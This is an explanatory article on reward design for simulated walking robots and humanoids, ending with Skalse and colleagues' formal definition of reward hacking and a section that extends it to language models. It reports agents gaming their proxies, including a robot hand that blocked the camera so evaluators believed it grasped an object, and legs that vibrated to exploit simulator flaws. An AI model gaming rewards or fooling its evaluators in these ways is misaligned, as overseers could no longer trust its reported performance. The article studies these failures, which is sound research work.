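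The walker reliably learned to jump over gaps and hurdles and to duck under platforms across repeated training runs. By the end it cleared hurdles nearly as tall as itself. The quadruped also learned to jump, and to distinguish obstacles it had to climb from those it could walk around.

Heess and colleagues suspect that odd gaits are partly overfitting, in which an agent finds a peculiar solution that works only in one setting. To test this, they trained walkers and quadrupeds on flat ground or on hurdles, then changed the friction, the slope, the ground surface or the strength of the motors. The policies trained on hurdles tended to perform better under these changes, sometimes by a wide margin.

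### How an obstacle changes which gait pays

The earlier example of a 10-second episode shows why obstacles matter. On flat ground, the crawler covers 8 metres, and a novice runner that falls after two seconds on average covers 6. Now put a hurdle 2 metres from the start that the crawler cannot get over, so it earns only 2 metres. The runner has a 72 per cent chance of reaching the hurdle on its feet. If it then clears the hurdle with probability q, and a failed jump ends its progress, its expected distance in metres is about

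1.7 + 4.3q

Running now scores higher than crawling if the runner clears the hurdle more than about 7 per cent of the time. If the hurdle were farther away, 4 metres from the start, the runner would have to clear it about 36 per cent of the time, because the crawler would earn more reward before it had to stop.

The obstacle has this effect only if it stops the ground gait. A crawling figure might drag itself over a low hurdle, and a wall it can go around barely slows it down. An obstacle also doesn't necessarily correct a reward that penalizes running too heavily. With the effort weight of 0.005, running loses 1.0 per second with or without a hurdle. The best policy may be to crawl up to the hurdle and lie still, unless a single jump loses less reward than the figure would earn by crawling beyond the hurdle.

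### Gradual difficulty

A very tall hurdle gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from, because it has to clear the hurdle by chance before training can reinforce the jump. Designers therefore often use a curriculum, which starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones.

Heess and colleagues trained the planar walker on two hurdle courses. One mixed low and high hurdles at random, while in the other the hurdles started low and got higher along the track. During training, they tested both policies on separate easy and hard courses, and the policy trained with gradually higher hurdles improved faster on both.

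Suppose an agent early in training clears one low hurdle in five and never clears a high one. If the course starts with low hurdles, a fifth of its episodes include a successful jump. That drops to a tenth if low and high hurdles are mixed evenly at random, because half the episodes then begin with a hurdle the agent cannot clear. A course with rising hurdles also matches difficulty to the agent's progress, since the agent reaches higher hurdles only after clearing the lower ones.

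The published comparison shows one representative policy for each course and concerns the speed of learning. It did not include a course with only high hurdles. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) comes closer to that test. It reports training a two-legged walker from scratch on three very difficult courses, five times each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the success threshold of 230. The walkers moved forward and then froze in front of the obstacles, because falling carried a penalty of 100. One lowered a foot into the first gap and balanced there until time ran out.

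Walkers that started on flat ground and trained on gradually harder courses often mastered the easiest class of target course but failed on the harder classes. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, which favours POET in the comparison.

### A walker that learned to stand up

POET creates new courses by altering old ones and trains an agent on each. It accepts a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents, and it regularly tries agents on one another's courses. One of its runs contains an example similar to the crawling one.

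On flat ground, the walker learned to move forward while kneeling. POET then made a version of the course with small stumps and started a copy of the kneeling agent on it. The copy often stumbled, but after several hundred more rounds of training it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. POET moved this agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling one and continued to improve.

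The upright agent eventually scored 349 on flat ground, while the kneeling agent scored 309 with the same amount of training. The kneeling agent hardly changed its gait over 3,000 rounds on the flat course. Both agents had the same body, reward and ground for these scores, so by Ng's test, the kneeling gait was a search failure. However, this is a single case, and the reward also included the penalty for falls and small penalties for tilting and torque.

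### What else kept the bodies off the floor

The rewards that Heess and colleagues used were simple, but they were not pure distance rewards. The planar walker received

reward = 10v + 0.5n − |h − 1.2| − 10·[h < 0.3] − 0.1 × Σu²

Here v is forward velocity, n is 1 for an upright torso and 0 for a horizontal one, and h is the torso's height above the feet in metres. A condition in square brackets equals 1 when it is true and 0 otherwise, and Σu² is the sum of the squared motor commands.

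Suppose the walker crawled at 0.8 metres per second with its torso 0.2 metres above its feet. Before the motor penalty, it would score 8 − 1 − 10 = −3 per step, while standing still would score 0.5. It would have to crawl faster than 1.15 metres per second to score higher than standing still. The posture terms therefore discouraged slow crawling even without hurdles.

The humanoid's reward had no posture terms. It included a bonus of 0.02 per step for not falling, the same as the humanoid earned per step by moving forward at 2 centimetres per second. A bonus that small could hardly have discouraged crawling, but the rules for ending an episode could have.

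The researchers tried two such rules. One ended the episode when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet, and the other when it came within 1.1 metres of the ground. The second prevents crawling. The first may not, if the distance is measured in a straight line, because a figure stretched out on its belly keeps its head far from its feet. Height cutoffs can therefore determine the gait, even though designers commonly use them, as Dharna and colleagues explain, to save computing time on episodes in which the agent has already fallen.

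The experiments are good evidence that obstacles can produce jumping without a special reward for it. They don't show that obstacles alone prevent crawling, because the humanoid always trained with one of the two rules. Even with those rules, some humanoids moved poorly, although several on each terrain performed well and looked good.

### Rewarding arrival at a target

In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin and colleagues changed both the terrain and the reward. They gave a simulated four-legged robot a target 1 to 5 metres away and six seconds to reach it. Only the last second earned the main reward:

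reward = 1 / (1 + d²)

where d is the distance to the target in metres. The robot earned the full amount at the target and half of it from a metre away. The route and the speed along the way did not affect this reward.

The usual alternative, rewarding a robot for matching a commanded velocity, discourages jumping. The robot has to speed up before a wide gap and slows down when it lands, and both changes reduce its reward. The researchers compared the two methods with a third, which rewarded closeness to the target at every step. They recorded the hardest terrain that each policy crossed at least 95 per cent of the time.

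| Terrain | Matching a commanded velocity | Closeness to target at every step | Closeness to target at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of gap | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Depth of pit | 0.1 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |
| Height of stair | 0.22 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |

The middle column is closest to a distance reward because it also favours moving forward as fast as possible. Rewarding only the final position let the robot cross gaps nearly twice as wide, although the researchers had not separately tuned the version that gave a reward at every step.

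With the new reward, the robot lunged or leaned towards the target at the last moment if the reward period was too short. Because the reward came so late, the agent also needed a temporary reward for moving in the right direction, which the researchers removed once the main reward reached half its maximum. Training was also less stable, and changing the random seed could make a run fail.

A reward for arrival doesn't favour an upright gait either. The robot climbed out of the pit by putting its front feet over the edge and pushing with its back knees, which was what the researchers wanted. A humanoid that crawls at 0.8 metres per second could cover 4 metres in the five seconds before the reward begins. On open ground it would reach three-quarters of the targets, and a penalty on effort might make crawling the better choice. The designer would have to set a tighter time limit or put obstacles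 in the way.

*Parkour in the Wild* (2025) used the same kind of reward to train nine separate skills, including jumping, climbing and crossing narrow beams. Each skill still needed its own curriculum and reward tuning, which the paper calls "lengthy and cumbersome".

### Terrain curricula for humanoids

Researchers now commonly train humanoids on grids of terrain that range from easy to hard. In *LoComposition*, a four-legged robot moves up a level if it travels more than half the length of its patch of terrain, and down a level if it covers less than half the distance it was commanded to travel. *PRIOR* (2026) also bases difficulty on distance travelled, for a humanoid on stairs and boxes. Like a distance reward, such a rule doesn't depend on how the agent moves, so an agent that crawls far enough advances to harder terrain until an obstacle stops it.

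*Walk the PLANC* (2026) instead requires a humanoid to cross a course of stepping stones three times in a row before the course gets harder. This prevents a single lucky crossing from raising the difficulty, but the difficulty never goes down again.

Other designers make the first attempts easier. In *Watch Your Step*, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2026) pull the simulated robot upwards with a force equal to half its weight on the easiest terrain. The force shrinks as the average terrain level rises and disappears at the fifth of ten levels. In *BeamDojo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first let a humanoid walk on flat ground while its terrain map shows stepping stones. A step into an imaginary gap reduces the reward but doesn't end the episode, so the robot can keep practising. It later trains on real gaps in the simulator, where a misstep ends the episode.

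A robot can also avoid the obstacles. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, explain that random velocity commands can lead a humanoid to spin in place instead of crossing the terrain. They instead chose flat, reachable patches of ground as targets and commanded the robot to walk towards them. In simulation, their full method got the robot onto a 40-centimetre platform in every trial. With ordinary random commands, the robot succeeded in 12 per cent of trials, and often turned around or did not attempt the climb.

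Their training also rewarded the robot for resembling recorded or computer-generated examples of walking. Without this reward, the robot never got onto the platform, even though it trained on platforms of many heights, but it still crossed 60-centimetre gaps in more than 99 per cent of trials. Varied terrain and the remaining reward terms were therefore enough for the gaps but not for the platform. *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that shaping the reward can often train four-legged robots to do parkour but works poorly for humanoids, because they have so many joints to coordinate.

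Terrain can also favour jumping when the designer wants something else. In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) wanted a humanoid to climb onto platforms higher than its legs are long. They note that training often settles on violent jumps that could damage a real robot. Their reward subtracts 1 at every step unless the robot beats its best progress so far. The size of the improvement makes no difference, so the robot gains nothing by leaping. With this reward and a penalty for hard impacts, the real robot climbed onto platforms 0.8 metres high.

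In *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour*, Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid on obstacles about 0.4, 0.6 and 1 metre high, with separate human demonstrations for each height. Once it had learned the basic movements, they halved the weight on imitation and rewarded it for finding firm support for its hands and knees. The real robot completed 29 of 30 trials on single obstacles.

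## Showing or judging the motion instead of describing it

A designer who cannot write a formula for running can usually recognise a run, and may have a recording of one. Researchers have therefore rewarded agents for resembling recorded motion, or learned a reward from people's choices between video clips. They have also used language models to write the formula. These methods supply many of the requirements that a distance reward omits, but each relies on a new proxy.

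### Copying a recording

In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to copy short clips of motion capture, which records how an actor's body moves. The clip, or reference motion, gives the pose at each moment but not the torques that would produce it, so the agent still has to find those by trial and error.

At each step, the program compares the character with the recording at the same moment:

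imitation reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × joint speed + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × centre of mass

Each term equals 1 for a perfect match and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows. The pose term, for example, is

pose = e^(−2Σd²)

where d is the difference at each joint, in radians, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. If one joint is off by half a radian, or about 29 degrees, and the rest match, the term falls to 0.61.

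A figure that crawls when the recording shows a run earns very little. If its centre of mass is half a metre too low, the centre-of-mass term falls to 0.08. Its hips are bent by about a right angle and its hands are nearly a metre from where they should be, so the terms for joint angles and hand position are close to zero. Even if every joint moved at the right speed, the crawl would earn at most about 0.11 per step out of a possible 1.

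The recording therefore supplies requirements that the designer never wrote down, including an upright torso, alternating legs and a plausible rhythm. The reward favours running only because the designer chose a recording of a run. Peng and colleagues used the same formula to teach their humanoid 24 skills, including crawling. The crawl earned 93 per cent of the highest possible return and the run 95 per cent.

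Peng and colleagues also changed how episodes start and end. Each episode begins at a random point in the recording, so a character learning a backflip sometimes starts upside down in mid-air. This lets it practise the landing before it can perform the take-off, and discover early that a full rotation earns reward. As in *Humanoid*, an episode ends early if the character falls, but here a fall means that a part such as the torso or head has touched the ground. They explain that without this rule, most of the early training data would show the character struggling on the floor.

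To test both rules, they removed each in turn. The scores below are average returns, where 1 is the highest possible.

| Skill | Both rules | No starts along the recording | No early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Early termination made a large difference to the three acrobatic skills. Without it, the character could fall over and mime the movement while lying on the ground. This still earned reward, partly because the pose and joint-speed terms carry 75 per cent of the weight, and a figure on its back can bend its joints much as a kicking person does. Miming was a search failure, because training missed the real movement, which scored about twice as much.

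Walking hardly depended on either rule. The character learned to walk even when a fall did not end the episode, so for this skill the recording was enough to keep it upright. Most of these figures come from one training run each, although Peng and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across repeated runs.

### What a good match can hide

The backflip shows that a tracking reward is still a proxy. When training episodes did not start from points along the recording, the character never learned to flip in mid-air. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, but earned 92 per cent of the return earned by the character trained with both rules. A designer who looked only at the returns might have accepted the hop. The recorded character is upright for part of a backflip, so the hop can match many of the poses without the rotation.

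Copying a motion can also conflict with its purpose. In one task, the humanoid had to throw a ball at a target while imitating a baseball pitch, with the reward weighted 0.7 for imitation and 0.3 for the target. In another, it had to kick a target while imitating a spinning kick. Peng and colleagues measured how often the humanoid succeeded under three rewards.

| Task | Imitation and target | Imitation only | Target only |
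|---|---|---|---|
| Kick the target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw a ball at the target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Without a reference motion, the humanoid ran towards the target with the ball in its hand instead of throwing it, and this succeeded more often than throwing. Judged by success rate, this was a specification failure, because the reward measured where the ball went but not whether the humanoid threw it. The kicking task looks more like a search failure. The humanoid that imitated a kick hit the target far more often than the one rewarded only for hitting it, so the reference motion helped the agent find a better solution to the original task.

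### A recording the body cannot follow

Motion capture records a movement that a real body made, but a reference motion that an animator writes by hand may be physically impossible. Bora ran into this problem when training the simulated humanoid to lift one leg. The hand-written poses stayed within every joint limit, but in the lifted pose the centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. A body can hold a pose on one foot only if its centre of mass is above that foot, so the humanoid could not follow the reference without falling.

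Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the random exploration. Each changed the quantity it was meant to change, but the humanoid still kept both feet on the ground instead of standing on one leg when the random variation in its actions was switched off. The reward included a large penalty for failure, so the best policy was to match the reference as closely as possible without falling. Extra reward terms could change which safe motion came closest to the reference, but the humanoid could not perform the reference motion itself.

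Averaging the tracking error hid the problem. Bora's training program made the task harder whenever the error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The average stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 radians, or about 4 degrees, while the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees. One joint out of ten missing by that much for 30 per cent of the motion adds only about 0.03 radians to the average. Bora recommends checking the largest error and whether the foot has left the ground.

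Bora repaired the reference motion by tilting the supporting leg 20 degrees. Each degree moved the centre of mass about 0.95 centimetres, so 22 degrees would have closed the gap, and 20 left 2 centimetres. The program then added the repaired motion directly to the policy's commands, so that a policy with an output of zero would already attempt the lift. The repaired motion kept the foot clear of the ground throughout with no help from the policy. A policy that had to learn the tilt from the reward alone tilted the leg only 1 to 3 degrees.

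The physical argument applies beyond Bora's robot, because no reward can make a body balance with its weight in the wrong place. If a character doesn't run like the recording, the designer should check whether the character's body can perform that run before adjusting the reward. Recordings of people are more likely than hand-written poses to be physically possible for the character, but only if its proportions and strength are fairly close to a person's.

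### Learning a style from recordings

The *DeepMimic* reward compares the character with one particular pose at each moment, which ties it to a fixed timing. A looser method, adversarial motion priors, rewards motion that looks like it could have come from a set of recordings. Peng and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for animated characters, and *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1.

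The method trains a second neural network, the discriminator, alongside the policy. The discriminator receives two successive states of a body and has to tell whether they come from the recordings or from the policy. Training pushes its output, D, towards 1 for recorded motion and towards −1 for the policy's motion. The program then turns that output into a style reward:

style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

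The reward is 1 when the discriminator classifies the motion as a recording (D = 1), 0.75 when its output is halfway between the two classes (D = 0), and 0 when it classifies the motion as the policy's (D = −1). As the policy improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences between the policy's motion and the recordings, and the policy then has to remove those too.

Escontrela and colleagues weighted the style reward at 0.65 and a reward for following commanded velocities at 0.35. They used 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning, which they adapted to the robot's proportions. They compared the resulting policy with one trained with only the velocity reward and another trained with a published reward that had 13 hand-designed style terms.

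| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured speed, velocity reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Measured speed, hand-designed style | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Measured speed, learned style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Cost of transport, velocity reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Cost of transport, hand-designed style | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
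| Cost of transport, learned style | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

With only the velocity reward, the simulated robot moved by vibrating its legs violently against the ground, which partly exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. The researchers considered this too dangerous to try on the real robot. Yet this policy followed the commanded speeds most closely, with an average error of about 0.02 metres per second, compared with 0.06 for each of the other policies. At the lowest speed, it used about 13 times as much energy per metre as the policy with the learned style.

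The figures suggest a specification failure. The dog-like gait scored slightly worse on what the velocity reward measured, so a better search under that reward would not have favored it. The case resembles the crawling example because rewarding forward speed alone produced a gait that was fast and accurate but unusable.

The recordings gave the robot smooth movement, moderate effort and coordinated legs without a separate reward term for any of them. The robot also changed gait with speed, from a pace at about 1 metre per second to a canter at 2, as a dog might. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that it uses little energy because evolution has made dogs efficient walkers. The reward had no energy term, so that benefit depended on the choice of animal and on how well its movements suited the robot.

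The new proxy is the discriminator's score. The discriminator evaluates two states at a time, a thirtieth of a second apart, so it can detect a jerk more easily than a fault that develops over several seconds. A character could also earn a high style reward by repeating only one of the recorded movements. The designer still has to choose the recordings and decide how much weight to give style relative to speed.

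### Human-like motion that scores lower

If a recording adds requirements that the original reward lacks, people should sometimes prefer a motion that scores lower on that reward. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated humanoid called Meta Motivo.

They first trained the humanoid on no particular task, using about 29 hours of motion capture. The result was a large family of policies, each of which the program can select with a list of numbers, z. A discriminator rewarded the policies for resembling the recordings. When someone later supplies a reward function, r, the program chooses a policy without further training. It takes a sample of states and calculates

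z = average of r(s) × B(s)

where B(s) is a list of numbers with which the network has learned to summarise the state s. States with a high reward therefore count most in the choice of policy.

The researchers compared this model with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they trained from scratch on each of 45 rewards. TD3's average return was 250, and Meta Motivo's was 152, or 61 per cent of TD3's. They then showed 50 people pairs of videos without revealing which system had produced each one. The raters found the two about equally successful at the tasks, but judged Meta Motivo more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and TD3 in 4 per cent.

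Meta Motivo's return was lower partly because it moves more like a human, and partly because it had never trained on any of these rewards, while TD3 had trained on each one. Even so, the reward was a poor measure of quality. Raters did not find TD3 noticeably better at the task despite its higher return, and they thought its motion looked much worse.

The researchers also wrote some deliberately vague rewards. The one for running was 1 whenever the horizontal speed exceeded about 1.4 metres per second and 0 otherwise, which is a distance reward reduced to a single threshold. TD3 learned behaviour they describe as completely unnatural. Meta Motivo ran forward like a person, although the reward did not specify a direction. They attribute this to the recordings, in which most runs probably go forward.

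### Good gaits that nobody has recorded

Imitation works less well when the best movement is missing from the recordings. Tirinzoni and colleagues' model earned on average 87 per cent as much reward as TD3 on ordinary locomotion tasks, but only 48 per cent on crawling, 38 per cent on a jump and 16 per cent on a handstand. They report that it performs poorly on movements far from the motion-capture data, especially movements on the ground. A bias against crawling helps a designer who wants the character to run, but hinders one who wants it to escape from a low tunnel.

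The bias can be strong. Escontrela and colleagues weight the task reward at 0.35 and the style reward at 0.65. If each reward has a maximum of 1, a gait unlike anything in the recordings can total at most 0.35, however well it performs the task, because it earns no style reward. A gait with a perfect style earns at least 0.65 even if it makes no progress on the task. The agent would therefore learn to avoid any gait that the discriminator scored as wholly unlike the recordings.

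Some good gaits would fail this test. The six-legged robot that recovered from a broken leg found gaits that hardly used that leg, and the robot in *MOBIUS* travels fastest by rolling. A reward for resembling a healthy insect or a walking person would have counted against both. There is also no real motion to compare against when a character's body has no living counterpart. Peng and colleagues had no motion capture for their dragon and their Tyrannosaurus, so an artist drew the reference motions, and the characters learned the artist's idea of how such an animal walks.

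In practice, the restriction is usually looser. Peng and colleagues gave a humanoid a recording of someone walking straight ahead and trained it on a narrow, winding path, where it learned to turn. Another humanoid copied a landing recorded on flat ground and adapted it to a jump from a two-metre ledge. Escontrela and colleagues' robot followed speeds that did not appear in its 4.5 seconds of data. In all these cases, the agent adapted a recorded movement rather than inventing a different kind of gait.

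Liu and Lau (2025), in *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, used the motion of a very simple walker in place of motion capture. They first trained this walker, a two-dimensional model with one block for a body and two springs for legs. Because it is so simple, it learns quickly, and its movements respect the basic physics of walking. A discriminator then compared it with a full humanoid on five measurements: the height of the centre of mass and the horizontal and vertical position of each foot.

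At target speeds of 1 and 4 metres per second, the humanoid learned stable, symmetrical gaits and followed the target more accurately than one trained on speed alone. The method does not need recordings of people, but it is limited by what its model, a block on two springs, can do. The model has no arms, knees or head, so the five measurements do not show whether the humanoid is swinging its arms naturally or waving them about. The model also walks only on its feet, so it provides no example of any other way to travel.

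### Choosing between two clips

People can often judge a motion they cannot perform or record. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such judgements to train agents that had no access to a written reward. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and either chose the better one, called it a tie or declined to compare them.

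A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to explain these choices. It assigns a reward to each step, and the program adds up the rewards in each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

Suppose the predictor gives a clip of running a total of 3 and a clip of crawling a total of 1. The formula predicts that the person will choose the run 88 per cent of the time. If they do, training changes the predictor little, but if they choose the crawl, training raises the crawl's total relative to the run's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the prediction from 88 to 84 per cent and limits the effect of a single mistake.

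Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward. The policy produces new behaviour, the program selects new pairs of clips, and the person's answers improve the predictor. To save time, the researchers trained three predictors and asked the person mostly about pairs on which the three disagreed.

In the best-known experiment, a one-legged simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The clips lasted about 1.5 seconds, so the person saw at most 45 minutes, or roughly 1 per cent, of the robot's movement.

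The researchers also tried to write a reward for the backflip by hand, which took two hours. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the research, the hand-written version worked but looked "a lot less elegant". It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that rose slightly with height, joint motion and backward movement. It had no term for a smooth take-off or a clean landing, which a viewer can reward without naming. The comparison is only suggestive, because it involves one robot and one formula, and the researchers who developed the method both gave the feedback and judged the result.

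Christiano and colleagues tested this method on standard simulated bodies that already had a written reward. With 700 comparisons between clips, made by people or by a program, agents did nearly as well as those trained on the written reward. The researchers had first replaced the rules that end an episode at a fall, which give the agent information about the task, with a penalty that it had to learn about from the comparisons. The four-legged Ant learned better from people than from a program that chose clips by their true reward. The researchers think this is because they had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which guided its learning.

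A person can guide the search in this way before the figure has learned a good gait. Even if the crawling figure has never run, the evaluator can choose the clip in which its torso rises a little higher. The reward predictor then replaces the extra reward terms that a designer would otherwise have to tune by hand.

### When the evaluator is wrong

This method uses a person's approval of a short video as the new proxy. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators approved, the predictor learned to reward the pose, and the policy learned to produce it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

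The agent did not need to know about the camera or the evaluator to learn this. Some of its early attempts happened to look like a grasp from that angle, and the evaluator approved of them. The same could happen with a running task. If the camera showed only the upper body, an evaluator might approve of a figure shuffling along on its knees.

Some requirements are not visible in a video. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from the standard rewards because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. A gait that looks relaxed may strain the motors, and comparing more clips would not reveal it. A clip of one or two seconds is also too short to show a character slowly drifting off course or falling after half a minute.

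The instructions given to evaluators also matter. Paid evaluators comparing clips of a two-legged walker were told in writing to give first priority to moving the centre of the robot to the right, and to consider height only if the two clips were about equal on that measure. An evaluator who followed these instructions would have preferred a fast crawl to a slow walk, so the method would have reproduced the distance reward with a person in place of the formula. The researchers did this deliberately to match the benchmark's existing reward, but a designer who wants a run would have to give evaluators different instructions.

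The timing of the feedback also affects the result. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the predictor learned only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going endlessly. The early clips contained too little good play for the predictor to learn the value of winning points. For the same reason, a predictor that has seen only clumsy crawling may poorly estimate the reward for a skilled crawl, and the policy may exploit the error until someone corrects it.

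### Rewards written by language models

A designer can also describe the task in words and let a language model write the reward function. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a short description of a task and the source code of the simulated environment, but no existing reward function. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in code. The program trained an agent with each one and scored the agents by a separate measure of success, called the fitness function.

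GPT-4 then received the best reward, along with a report on how its individual terms and the fitness score had changed during training. If one term had hardly changed, for example, GPT-4 could rescale, rewrite or drop it. It wrote 16 new versions per cycle, for five cycles. Each task had five independent runs, which produced up to 400 candidate rewards in total.

Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. The researchers who designed the tasks had written the human rewards, and the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit those rewards, so the comparison did not favour Eureka in that respect. But Eureka had the advantage of testing hundreds of candidates. It used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models, so these results are now mainly of historical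 interest.

A language model can supply common knowledge about a task. Its training data includes many descriptions of running, so the model may add a reward term for an upright torso even if the designer forgets to ask for one. The procedure also follows Booth and colleagues' advice to keep a fixed measure of the task separate from the training reward.

The fitness function, however, is still a proxy for what the designer wants. Suppose a designer asks for a running humanoid and uses distance as the fitness function. GPT-4 might write one reward that leads to a careful upright run of 30 metres and another that leads to a fast roll of 40 metres. Eureka would keep the second and ask for improved versions of it. The instruction "make the humanoid run" affects which rewards GPT-4 writes, but Eureka chooses among them by distance alone.

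The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each extra shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. A language model can write long formulas with little effort, so it may add more exploitable terms than a person who has to tune each one by hand. *RHyVE* (2026) accordingly treats rewards written by language models as hypotheses that need verification.

Ma and colleagues also let people write comments, which GPT-4 used to revise the reward. A designer who saw the humanoid rolling could write that it should stay on its feet. This is easier than finding the right formula and weight, but the designer has to watch the motion and notice what is wrong.

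## When optimising a proxy goes wrong, from simulated bodies to language models

A recording, a human viewer or a language model can supply a better proxy than distance, but the agent still optimises a proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when that is safe, but the definition is so strict that almost no proxy meets it.

### A definition based on pairs of policies

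Call the return under the written reward the proxy return, and the return under a reward that captured everything the designer wants the true return. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

proxy return of π′ > proxy return of π, but true return of π′ < true return of π

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy score but lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable. The definition applies to a particular environment and set of policies.

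Suppose a simulated character has only three policies, and the designer can put a number on the true value of each.

| Policy | Distance (proxy) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 6 | 6 |
| Crawl | 8 | 2 |
| Run | 20 | 20 |

Distance is hackable here because switching from walking to crawling gains 2 metres but loses 4 units of true value. Both measures still rank running first, so an agent that found the best policy under the distance reward would run, as the designer wants. The harm comes only if training moves from the walk to the crawl and stops there, which is a search failure. Skalse and colleagues deliberately count such pairs because reinforcement learning often ends at a policy that is not the best one, and nobody can predict which policies it will pass through.

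A proxy can leave things out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot cleaning a house with three rooms that the owner values equally. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but the reward never ranks one clean room above two. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out, taken together, matters no more than any single thing the reward includes. A distance reward fails this test because a designer who wants the character to run cares far more about posture and gait than about two extra metres.

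### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

With only three policies, the designer could repair the proxy by rewarding only the distance beyond 10 metres. Walking and crawling would then earn 0 and running 10, so the reward would no longer favour the crawl over the walk. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking, as long as at least two of the policies differ in how often they visit each state and take each action.

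A real policy can also mix the three gaits. Suppose the character picks a gait at random at the start of each episode, running with probability 1/9 and crawling with probability 8/9. Its average score under the repaired proxy is 10/9, or about 1.1, while walking scores 0. Its average true value is (20 + 8 × 2)/9 = 4, while walking has a true value of 6. The mixture scores higher than walking on the proxy but has a lower true value, so the repaired proxy is still hackable.

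The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that this happens to every such repair once policies can vary freely. It assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. Rewards must not depend on earlier history, and the set of policies must contain an open set, meaning some policy together with all the policies sufficiently close to it. Under these conditions, a proxy that ranks the policies in the set differently from the true reward is hackable, unless one of the two reward functions gives every policy in the set the same return.

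The proof is easiest to follow for policies that can make a random choice at the start and stick to it. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixtures of these two policies cover every return in between, so any other policy, such as the walk, has a matching mixture under each reward. In the example, running in two episodes out of nine and crawling in the rest matches the walk's true value of 6, but the matching mixture under the repaired proxy contains no running. Any proportion of running between zero and two-ninths therefore beats the walk under the proxy but loses to it under the true reward. Such disagreements are avoided only if the two matching proportions are equal for every policy, and in that case both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

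The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum under the proxy, or only policies with very little randomness, because both sets contain open sets. It does not strictly cover a humanoid whose joint angles vary continuously, since Skalse and colleagues considered only finite environments.

A designer learns little from hearing that a reward is hackable, because the theorem applies to careful and careless rewards alike. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts pairs of policies that will never matter in practice. A dishwashing robot could in principle do more good by solving climate change, but it is very unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that future work should weight each pair by the chance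 of encountering it during training. Until then, they conclude that designers must restrict the available policies, limit the optimisation, or use methods that do not optimise a reward.

### A definition based on trusted behaviour

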